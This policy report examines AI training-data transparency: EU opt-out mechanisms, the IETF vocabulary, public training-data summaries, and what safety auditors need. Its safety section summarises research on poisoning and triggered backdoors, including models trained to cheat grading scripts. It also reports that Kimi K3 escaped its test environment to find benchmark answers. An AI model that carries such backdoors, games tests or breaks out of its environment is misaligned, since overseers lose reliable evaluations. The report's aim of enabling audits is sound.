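In July 2026 the Commission published a feasibility study of an opt-out registry. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found the registry technically feasible and proposed piloting a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies. The registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Someone could therefore register a work that isn't theirs, which is presumably one reason the study also covers dispute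 resolution. STM, the scientific publishers' trade body, says in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive and would not resolve whether AI companies comply.

STM is right about compliance, but the registry could also help auditors. To check its data against the registry, a developer has to compute a code for every file. If it keeps the codes and lookup dates, it has a catalogue of its training data. An auditor could search this catalogue for known dangerous papers and also find lightly edited copies, which ordinary fingerprints would miss. The auditor would still have to trust that the catalogue was complete.

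### The IETF's vocabulary

A crawler's operator can only apply an opt-out if they know what its terms mean, and "AI training" can mean several things. The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to agree on definitions. The group's main draft is *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026).

The September 2026 version has three categories. "AI Training" means using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI Use" means giving a generative model a file that the user did not directly provide, as when a chatbot fetches a news article to answer a question. "Search" means selecting files and sending people to them, with links and short excerpts but without generated summaries. A site that allows search also allows a company to train models on its pages if the company uses those models only for search.

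Software reads the draft's example, `train-ai=y, search=n`, as allowing training and disallowing search. Because the line doesn't mention AI use, the preference for that category is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a developer should do about unknowns. In the EU, Article 4 treats silence as permission. If two statements about the same file conflict, the more restrictive one applies by default.

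Cloudflare's label for AI training is `ai-train`, while the IETF draft's is `train-ai`, and software following the draft ignores labels it doesn't know. A parser built to the draft would therefore return "unknown" for the Shoptet shops' refusal of AI training.

Two passages in the draft concern disclosure. According to the first, a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server, so the recipient can't assume anything about who wanted it. The second would require developers who comply with training preferences to pass those preferences on with the finished model, either by describing the full range of preferences attached to the training data or by indicating which uses fit them. This small disclosure would show an auditor what the sites had permitted but not what their pages contained. The working group has an open issue about whether to include the second passage.

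None of the vocabulary is final. According to a note at the top of the draft, its contents do not reflect consensus. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) writes that the definition of training is close to settled, the definition of search is mostly agreed for now, and AI use is still being argued over.

In the meantime, on 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal for a few lines in robots.txt that would opt a site out of AI training for all crawlers at once. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced plans to support it. Cooper points out that it is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, that the IETF receives more than a thousand of them a year, and that the working group has not yet considered this one. She also thinks it could become the standard in practice if those four companies honour it. She is probably right, because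 it uses the vocabulary's definition of training, many existing crawlers can already read it, and site owners would not have to keep adding crawlers by name.

Adoption by the four companies will not make the signal uniform, though. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also stop Gemini from using a site's pages to ground its answers. Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will become available for training unless they switch to the new signal. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on the companies to honour the new signal.

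### The Code of Practice and its missing list

The AI Act requires providers to comply with opt-outs but does not specify which formats they have to read. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, is meant to address this. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that signatories commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI providers and content providers. They also commit to complying with other appropriate protocols, which can qualify either through a standards organisation or, if they are "generally agreed", through an EU-level process.

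Lawenda notes that adhering to the Code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law, and that rightholders can still reserve their rights by other appropriate means. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, checks both signatories and non-signatories.

The Commission held a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 to find out which opt-out protocols people could agree on, as Lawenda records. It sought state-of-the-art, technically practical and widely used solutions, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* describes how the Commission planned to hold workshops and then publish a list of generally agreed protocols, with a review at least every two years.

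CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation revealed strong disagreement. The Commission held its first workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary report soon afterwards. The Disruptive Competition Project describes widespread disagreement among participants and says that the Commission postponed the second workshop. It also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations, leaving AI developers underrepresented. Lawenda found that the list had still not appeared by October 2026. On 19 October, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences, listed "No agreed standard" among the problems in its *Key Issues* (2026).

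The technology firms want the Commission to support robots.txt and the IETF's work on it, and to leave TDMRep and embedded metadata off the list. Their best argument is that a crawler visiting billions of pages needs one unambiguous format, and that seven formats would contradict one another. Rightholders reply that whoever runs the server controls robots.txt. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt, and she has no control over other sites that copied the picture.

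Much of this dispute seems unnecessary. A crawler can read a location signal before it copies anything, but the signal doesn't cover copies hosted elsewhere. A registry lookup finds those copies, but only after the developer has obtained the file. The registry study recommends the registry as a complement to the existing signals for roughly this reason. The cost of running both is a fair concern for a small developer, but a much weaker one for companies that already filter and deduplicate billions of pages.

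Open Future and Creative Commons take intermediate positions. Open Future (2026) assessed a range of mechanisms in its response to the consultation, building on its earlier proposal for a shared opt-out vocabulary. Creative Commons asks for a standard and a public EU registry. It also says that legal uncertainty about the mining exceptions is already hurting public-interest research, so it wants clearer opt-outs but doesn't want more of the web closed.

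The European Parliament has sided with rightholders on the general question. In a resolution passed by 460 votes to 71 on 10 March 2026, it called the existing EU framework insufficient and asked for full enforcement, more transparency and fair pay for rightholders. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, stresses that Parliament did not ask for an end to the mining exception. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which replied that it is ultimately for the Court of Justice to decide what counts as a valid reservation.

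New legislation is possible. The Commission's call for evidence on a targeted copyright initiative closed on 25 June 2026 with 432 responses, according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). A second consultation ran until 3 November. The press release that launched it, the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, lists four topics, in this order: the use of protected works in AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and record producers, and copyright in research. In it, the Commission asks for views on possible future measures but proposes no new opt-out mechanism.

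### Who sets the signal

Article 4 assumes that a rightholder has made a decision. Lawenda tested that assumption by crawling every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl in October 2026, and 3,445,751 sites responded. He collected each site's robots.txt, TDMRep file, page headers and tags, and compared the robots.txt files with templates from web platforms and with one another. A file that matches a platform's template probably came from the platform. As a check, a language model labelled a separate sample of 300 sites, and it agreed with the classifier on whether an opt-out was present for 299 of them.

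Opt-outs were rare, ranging from 0.70 per cent of German sites to 3.82 per cent of Czech ones. Platform and hosting defaults, rather than site owners' own choices, accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet. Lawenda opened a trial shop on the platform and found the setting that refuses AI training already selected. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84 per cent, close to Germany's.

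| Who opts out | Platform or service | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, unless the owner objects | IdoSell (Poland) | 95.2% |
| The platform, unless the owner objects | Shoptet (Czech Republic) | 60.3% |
| The owner, by switching on a setting | Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| The owner, by switching on a setting | Squarespace | 0.19% |

Differences between each service's customers may explain some of the large gap between the two halves of the table. Cloudflare's figure also leaves out sites that block crawlers inside its network, because that blocking doesn't appear in the files Lawenda collected. But it is very hard to believe that Polish shopkeepers on IdoSell care hundreds of times more about AI training than people with Squarespace sites, and most of them have probably never seen the setting.

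It isn't clear whether a platform's default opt-out counts as the rightholder's express reservation. A developer would be unwise to ignore it, since software can't tell whether the rightholder chose the setting. Similarly, if a disclosure template comes with "no hazardous biological data" already ticked, an auditor will learn very little from the tick.

Lawenda also found that lists based on Common Crawl undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears in its archive or in any list based on it. To measure the effect, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete Slovak registry. Of the reachable sites missing from the Common Crawl list, 4.78 per cent opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent of those on it. The list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. An auditor who examines a dataset built from Common Crawl would also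 undercount opt-outs, because the sites that blocked the crawler are largely missing from the data.

Honouring opt-outs can change a dataset's composition as well as its size. Popular sites opt out far more often than obscure ones, and 31.3 per cent of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular did so. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2026), one of the earlier studies that Lawenda reviews, found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer that follows robots.txt may therefore end up with a higher proportion of misinformation in its news data, and a safety auditor would want to know about that even though the developer did nothing wrong.

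### Whether crawlers obey

Creative Commons told the Commission that AI companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, but the research findings are more mixed. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites and studied the server logs. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Such experiments work best for bots that identify themselves accurately, so they may well miss the least compliant ones. Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues (2026) study AI assistants in *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?*, but an assistant that fetches a page to answer a question isn't necessarily collecting training data.

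Researchers can run these experiments because `Disallow` governs visits, which servers record. The newer signals govern how companies use content, not whether their bots can fetch it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* describes the opt-out backed by the four companies in these terms, and Content Signals and the IETF vocabulary work the same way. These signals let a site owner express a more sensible wish, that people can find the site but companies don't train on it, but they make compliance much harder to check. A Czech shopkeeper might find in the server log that a crawler read `ai-train=no` and then fetched 400 product pages, but, as in the Like Company case, the log wouldn't show whether the pages went into a search index or a training run.

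## Safety questions that depend on training data

A rightsholder who opts out of AI training knows which pages to ask about, but a safety auditor often doesn't know which documents matter, and there may be only a few hundred among billions. How much a developer would have to disclose varies widely with the safety question, from a fingerprint of every file to little more than a date. An auditor could answer almost none of these questions from a breakdown by category, such as "mostly web pages, some code, some synthetic data".

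### Does the data contain illegal material?

LAION-5B, the image dataset in the Kneschke case, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images, plus new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of which outside parties had validated by the time the Stanford Internet Observatory released the report in December 2023. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, on parts of the dataset.

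Before this finding, anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators could produce sexual abuse images of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children, according to Fortune (2023). If the training data also contained real abuse images, cleaning the data became part of the remedy.

A description of the dataset could not have revealed that it contained links to illegal content. Both "images and captions from the public web" and "filtered for illegal content" would have been accurate. LAION had run filters before the release, but they missed some links.

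Thiel could identify abuse images from their fingerprints, or hashes, but not from descriptions. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for the abuse images they have catalogued. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or compressed copies. Thiel used both, but neither can find an image that nobody has catalogued, so he also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known ones.

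LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), its staff compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with a further list from Thiel. They removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, many of them probably dead by then. They never had to open a link, because LAION had computed hashes of the images in early 2023, originally to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset.

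The number of matches depended heavily on the hash list. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 entries, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's 14 million matched 1,129, and Thiel's list of only 3,114 matched 1,714, with some overlap between the lists. An auditor who had used only the first list would have found 18 entries and might have passed the dataset. The lists also go out of date. LAION's assurance covers only material that its partners knew about by July 2024, but anyone who keeps the dataset's hashes can check them against a newer list.

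A precise record also helps people who already hold the data. Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete any entries the new version lacks. LAION considers this safe because it also removed tens of millions of harmless entries, which makes the illegal links hard to pick out.

To answer this question, a developer would need to provide an exact fingerprint of every file for matching, and preferably a perceptual one too. It shouldn't publish the addresses of suspect files, since a public list of links can lead people to the images. An authorised body could do the matching privately. Naming the dataset and its version discloses much less but is still useful, because once Thiel had reported on LAION-5B, anyone who knew that a developer had used it knew what to ask next.

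### Has the developer removed dangerous knowledge?

Even one illegal image in a training set is too many. Dangerous knowledge is harder to define than illegal imagery, because the same virology paper can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Some developers try to remove the most worrying texts before training, and there is now good evidence that this can work.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology topics open to misuse. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. The strict version deleted every flagged document. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier, a small model that judged whether each text was about a dangerous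 topic. This cut the share of documents removed from that final phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself harmful. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models (training them further on a smaller dataset) with 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

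However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in their prompts. They did well on an open-book version of the test, which supplied a passage containing the answer. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if the information is easy to find online.

O'Brien and colleagues published their code, their models and the shares of documents they filtered out, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. They complain that the leading developers who mention filtering do not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they evaluated the result. An auditor could use these four items as a checklist.

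In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its learned parameters and run or modify it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the removal.

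The removal had a modest effect, as the filtered model still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered version solved. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3 per cent. Most of the gain in hacking ability since K3 therefore remained after the removal.

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security content in its general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. But Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pre-training is presumably still there. A developer's claim to have removed material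 from its training corpus is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which phase of training it means.

Outsiders can check part of Moonshot's claim. The company promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and anyone who has them can measure how well the model exploits software flaws. They can also fine-tune it on hacking material and see how quickly it improves. If it improves after a few dozen training steps, the knowledge was probably already in the model.

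They can't check the comparison with the 90.5 per cent version, because they don't have that version or Moonshot's internal test. To confirm that removing the data caused the difference, an auditor would need both, plus a list of the removed items. That list would show only what the filter caught. To find what it missed, the auditor would also need to search the remaining data or at least sample it randomly, although finding rare documents by sampling takes very large samples. A developer that keeps every document and attaches the filter results to it, as the DenseOn team did, could provide all this with fairly little effort.

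### Has anyone poisoned the data?

The developer knows about its own filter but may not know about poisoned documents, which an attacker plants hoping that a developer will train on them. The attacker may aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, while 100 were too few. The poisoned models wrote normally until a trigger appeared in their input, then produced gibberish. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

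In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens, or about one token in 620,000. A table of contents that rounds to a tenth of a per cent would be about 600 times too coarse to show them. An exact table would still list them, correctly, as web pages.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers carry out later, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But when they used fine-tuning to plant compliance with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, so it would be unwise to rely on a large dataset for protection.

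The most useful records for an auditor are the source, date and fingerprint of each document. They aren't enough on their own to identify a poisoned page. But if somebody later discovers that an attacker tampered with a site in a particular month, the developer can use them to find out within hours whether it trained on those pages, instead of having to guess.

Inspecting each dataset separately can also falsely reassure auditors. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained a trigger, and never without it. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect, so the behaviour depended on adding the clean data.

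In a second experiment, on a more worrying behaviour, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks to satisfy a grading script. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions asked with the trigger present, not far above the original model's 4.3 per cent. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The experiments covered only small models and fine-tuning, not pre-training. Still, the effect undermines a natural way of dividing up an audit, which is to test each dataset separately. Suppose a developer buys fine-tuning data from two vendors and tests each delivery by training a small model on it. Both deliveries could pass, and the combination could still produce a backdoor that neither vendor intended.

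The auditor therefore needs to know which datasets the developer combined, in which phase of training and in what proportions, even when given a list of datasets that each have their own safety certificate.

### Does harmless-looking data carry a harmful trait?

The training examples in the German experiment were lists of numbers with no German in them, although the model that wrote them had been instructed to answer only in German.

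Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes picks up the trait, and may name cats when asked about its favourite animal.

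An auditor could read every line of that dataset and find only numbers, so access to the files would not help, although it would have settled the matter for the LAION images. The auditor needs to know which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it had. The auditor also needs to know how the teacher and student models are related, because Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when both start from the same base model.

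Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Clarke and colleagues found that one of their models also learned the German trait when they fine-tuned all its parameters, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training went on. Subliminal learning may well matter less in ordinary training than the early results suggested.

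*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Developers now use a lot of model-written data. Clarke and colleagues point out that some, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If a specialist in finance had an unwanted trait, the combined model might show it only when discussing finance, and a general safety test would miss it.

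Developers could answer this question in a few lines per synthetic dataset, without revealing any copyrighted text. They would state which model and version generated the data, what instructions it was given, and whether it shares a base model with the model being trained. A bare entry for "synthetic data", like the one in OpenAI's California summary, gives none of this information.

### Had the model already seen the test?

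Auditors and developers judge safety partly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions and good answers were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model remembers them. Memorising questions about dangerous biology can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a tolerable mistake. But a model can also look safer than it is if it has memorised the right refusals in a test of harmful requests.

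A test score can be misleading even if the questions never leaked into the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they later trained models on documents containing deliberately false biology, they expected scores to fall further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect the documents tuned the models to biology well enough to exploit weaknesses in the questions. If text that merely resembles a test's subject matter can raise a score, training on the actual questions would very likely raise it more.

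A less obvious version of the same problem arises when a developer builds a training-data filter from material related to the test. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from 24,453 documents in a collection that accompanies WMDP, then measured success with WMDP-Bio. They say openly that the benchmark was their target, which is reasonable for a research project. But a developer who did the same would get a low score on this test without showing much about what the model knows of neighbouring topics. An auditor therefore needs to know how the filter relates to the test, as well as whether the test leaked.

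The developer or the auditor has to search the training text for questions from any benchmark that has been public for years, and allow for paraphrases and translations that an exact search would miss. For a test that the auditor writes today, a reliable date for the developer's last data collection is enough, because questions written later can't be in the training text. Moonshot's hacking test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, so the meaning of the 81 per cent depends partly on whether anyone had published solutions before the company finished gathering its data.

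Training records can't rule out every way a model could get the answers to a test. Constantin notes that in August Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Its score would have been invalid even if its training data had contained none of the test.

### Why not just test the model?

One objection to this record-keeping is that auditors should test a model's behaviour instead of examining its training data, because only the behaviour can harm users. Testing also requires much less from the developer, and auditors can test an open-weight model without permission.

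For dangerous abilities, testing a model is usually more useful than examining disclosures about its training data. A score of 81 per cent on real software flaws is more useful to someone defending a computer network than any list of files deleted from the training data. Even if the list is complete and accurate, the model could still hack well because it programs well. An auditor who has two weeks and must choose between the two should test the model.

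Even here, though, failing to draw out dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that a model lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a model could do, since somebody else may find a better attack. A failed attack is much more convincing evidence that the knowledge is absent when there is also evidence that the relevant documents were never in the training data.

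The objection is weak for backdoors. Clarke and colleagues' model never answered in German unless the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions and noticed nothing. Records of the training data may not reveal the trigger either, but the tester can at least search them for it. The objection doesn't apply to illegal images, because copying them is wrong whatever the generator produces. Repeating a test also can't settle doubts about the test itself.

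| Question | Minimum detail needed | Would a breakdown by category do? | Could testing the model do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there illegal material? | A fingerprint of every file, for an authorised body to match | No | No |
| Did the developer remove dangerous knowledge? | The phases filtered, the filter and its settings, identifiers of removed items, and a way to search or sample the rest | No | Mostly, if the concern is what the model can do |
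| Has anyone poisoned the data? | Source, date and fingerprint of each document, and which datasets the developer mixed in what proportions | No | Rarely, unless the tester knows the trigger |
| Does harmless-looking data carry a trait? | The model that generated each synthetic dataset, its instructions, and any base it shares with the new model | Only if it reliably shows no synthetic data at all | Partly, since triggered traits can stay hidden |
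| Had the model seen the test? | For a new test, the date of the last data collected; for an old one, a search of the text | No | Yes, with newly written questions |

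## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The EU and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU rule has applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, and California's has applied since January 2026. Lawmakers wrote both mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data ends up in a model, not for safety auditors. Auditors still have reason to read the summaries, because the leading developers used to publish very little. As late as March 2026, some offered only a paragraph or two about training data alongside their other documentation, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press.

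### The AI Act's template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source providers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Providers must follow the official template that the European Commission released in July 2025 after a consultation that drew over 430 responses. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what belongs in each field.

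The summary covers all data used in every phase of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. It excludes pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data size | The model's name, any model it modifies, the languages, the month of the last data collection, and one of three size ranges for each type of data | The exact size and the mix of sources |
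| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightholders, and for which types of data, such as text or images | Who licensed what |
| Other private data | The names of the main datasets if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description | The names of all other private datasets |
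| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection dates, the kinds of sites, and the top 10 per cent of domains | The remaining domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated the data, by name if they are on the market | The instructions those models received |
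| Other sources | A description, for example of examples written by hired staff | Details of individual datasets |
| Opt-outs | Whether it has signed the Code of Practice, and which opt-out protocols it honours | Which sites opted out, and when it checked |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it removes such content | The filters' settings and results |

The size ranges are wide. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The research models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens would fall in the same range as Olmo 3, which was trained on roughly ten times as much text.

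A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all public data of the same type used to train the model, measured after filtering. A provider therefore never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. The 24,453 documents from which O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of dangerous biology terms would fall far below that threshold.

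A provider ranks the domains it crawled itself by how much content it took from each, and lists the top tenth. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports some confusion about the scope of this requirement. On a plain reading, a large company that crawled five million domains would list 500,000 of them, and a start-up that crawled the same ones would list 1,000. A big scientific archive would probably appear on both lists. The Lake Balaton news portal might well appear on neither, as might an obscure site where somebody has planted 250 poisoned pages. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest.

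The domain list also does not cover pages that a developer gets from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A company that takes all its web text from Common Crawl has to name the dataset and link to it, but does not have to list any domains.

Two fields are useful to a safety auditor. The month of the last data collection helps to show that a model hadn't seen a newer test, and the names of the models that generated synthetic data give the auditor a starting point for investigating traits inherited from those models. But the synthetic-data field doesn't cover AI models that only clean or enrich a dataset, for instance by captioning pictures, so a developer could train an image generator on millions of machine-written captions without having to name the model that wrote them.

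The EU template has no specific field for dangerous knowledge. Providers must describe how they remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda, but a paper on how viruses spread is generally legal. Developers can use an optional box to report that they deleted worrying virology papers, but they don't have to disclose that they deleted none.

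The template is a six-page Word document that the European Commission offers for download. Most of its answers are ticks, dates and names that software could easily process, but providers have published their completed forms as web pages, PDFs and, in one case, a file on Google Drive. The Commission has said it aims to offer an online form.

### The trade-secret compromise

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets. Under Recital 107, the template should take account of trade secrets, so the Commission varied the required detail by data source. Providers must reveal most about public datasets, since those are public anyway, and very little about licensed data, since the rightholders already know what they agreed to. Providers do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed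 their sources.

This reasoning works for copyright, because a newspaper that has licensed its archive to an AI company already knows it has done so. But a safety auditor is not a party to the contract. A developer could license the complete archive of a virology journal and comply with the template by ticking "yes" and then "text", without naming the journal.

Open Future, which had drafted its own blueprint for the template, accepts that the Commission adopted the blueprint's categories of data and list of the interests at stake. But in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the Commission replaced exact figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. Developers, by contrast, had become increasingly reluctant to disclose their data as competition grew, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, written when the template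 was still a draft.

Developers have the strongest case for keeping the mix of their training data secret. Finding out how much code, mathematics and web text to combine takes many expensive training runs, which a rival could avoid by reading the proportions in a public document. The argument is much weaker for other details an auditor might want. It is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing which Common Crawl archives a company used or the month in which it stopped collecting data.

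*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) raises a different objection, that even a much more detailed list of contents would not explain why a developer chose them. Developers improvise and make many judgement calls when they build datasets, but their documentation later makes those choices look inevitable. Orr points out, for example, that nobody outside the leading companies knows how their crawlers choose which pages to collect. An auditor looking for illegal images hardly needs the developer's reasons, since the task is to find out whether the images are in the data. But an auditor examining how the data was filtered would want to know why, for example, the developer set the threshold for treating a biology paper as dangerous where it did.

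The compromise also limits what the regulator will check. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission states that the Office will not go through individual works or check whether a provider used specific content. Although providers have a duty to report accurately and in good faith, the Office's routine checks are unlikely to expose a false summary that is complete and plausible.

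### The grades so far

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries with funding from Mozilla. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The lab split the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, and important questions carry more weight. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Scores for accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information. One evaluator scores each summary and another checks the scores.

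The evaluators work from the published documents, so the grades show how well a company has filled in the form, and a false answer could score as highly as a true one. The method also skips questions that don't apply, which favours companies whose data falls under the template's lightest rules. Bria AI, which makes image generators, states that it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data. Its section on private data scored 100 per cent, yet an auditor could learn almost nothing from it about what the pictures show. The evaluators also set the weights by their own view of what matters, which they hadn't yet tested with providers, rightholders or regulators.

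A search in January 2026 found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. That month, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. The EU law had applied to new models for five months by then, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that the large providers were ignoring even a diluted standard.

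The European Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training-data summaries and thought 20 were missing. By early December, the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Some of the growth reflects new models and a longer search, but the timing is fairly good evidence that the prospect of a fine leads providers to publish summaries.

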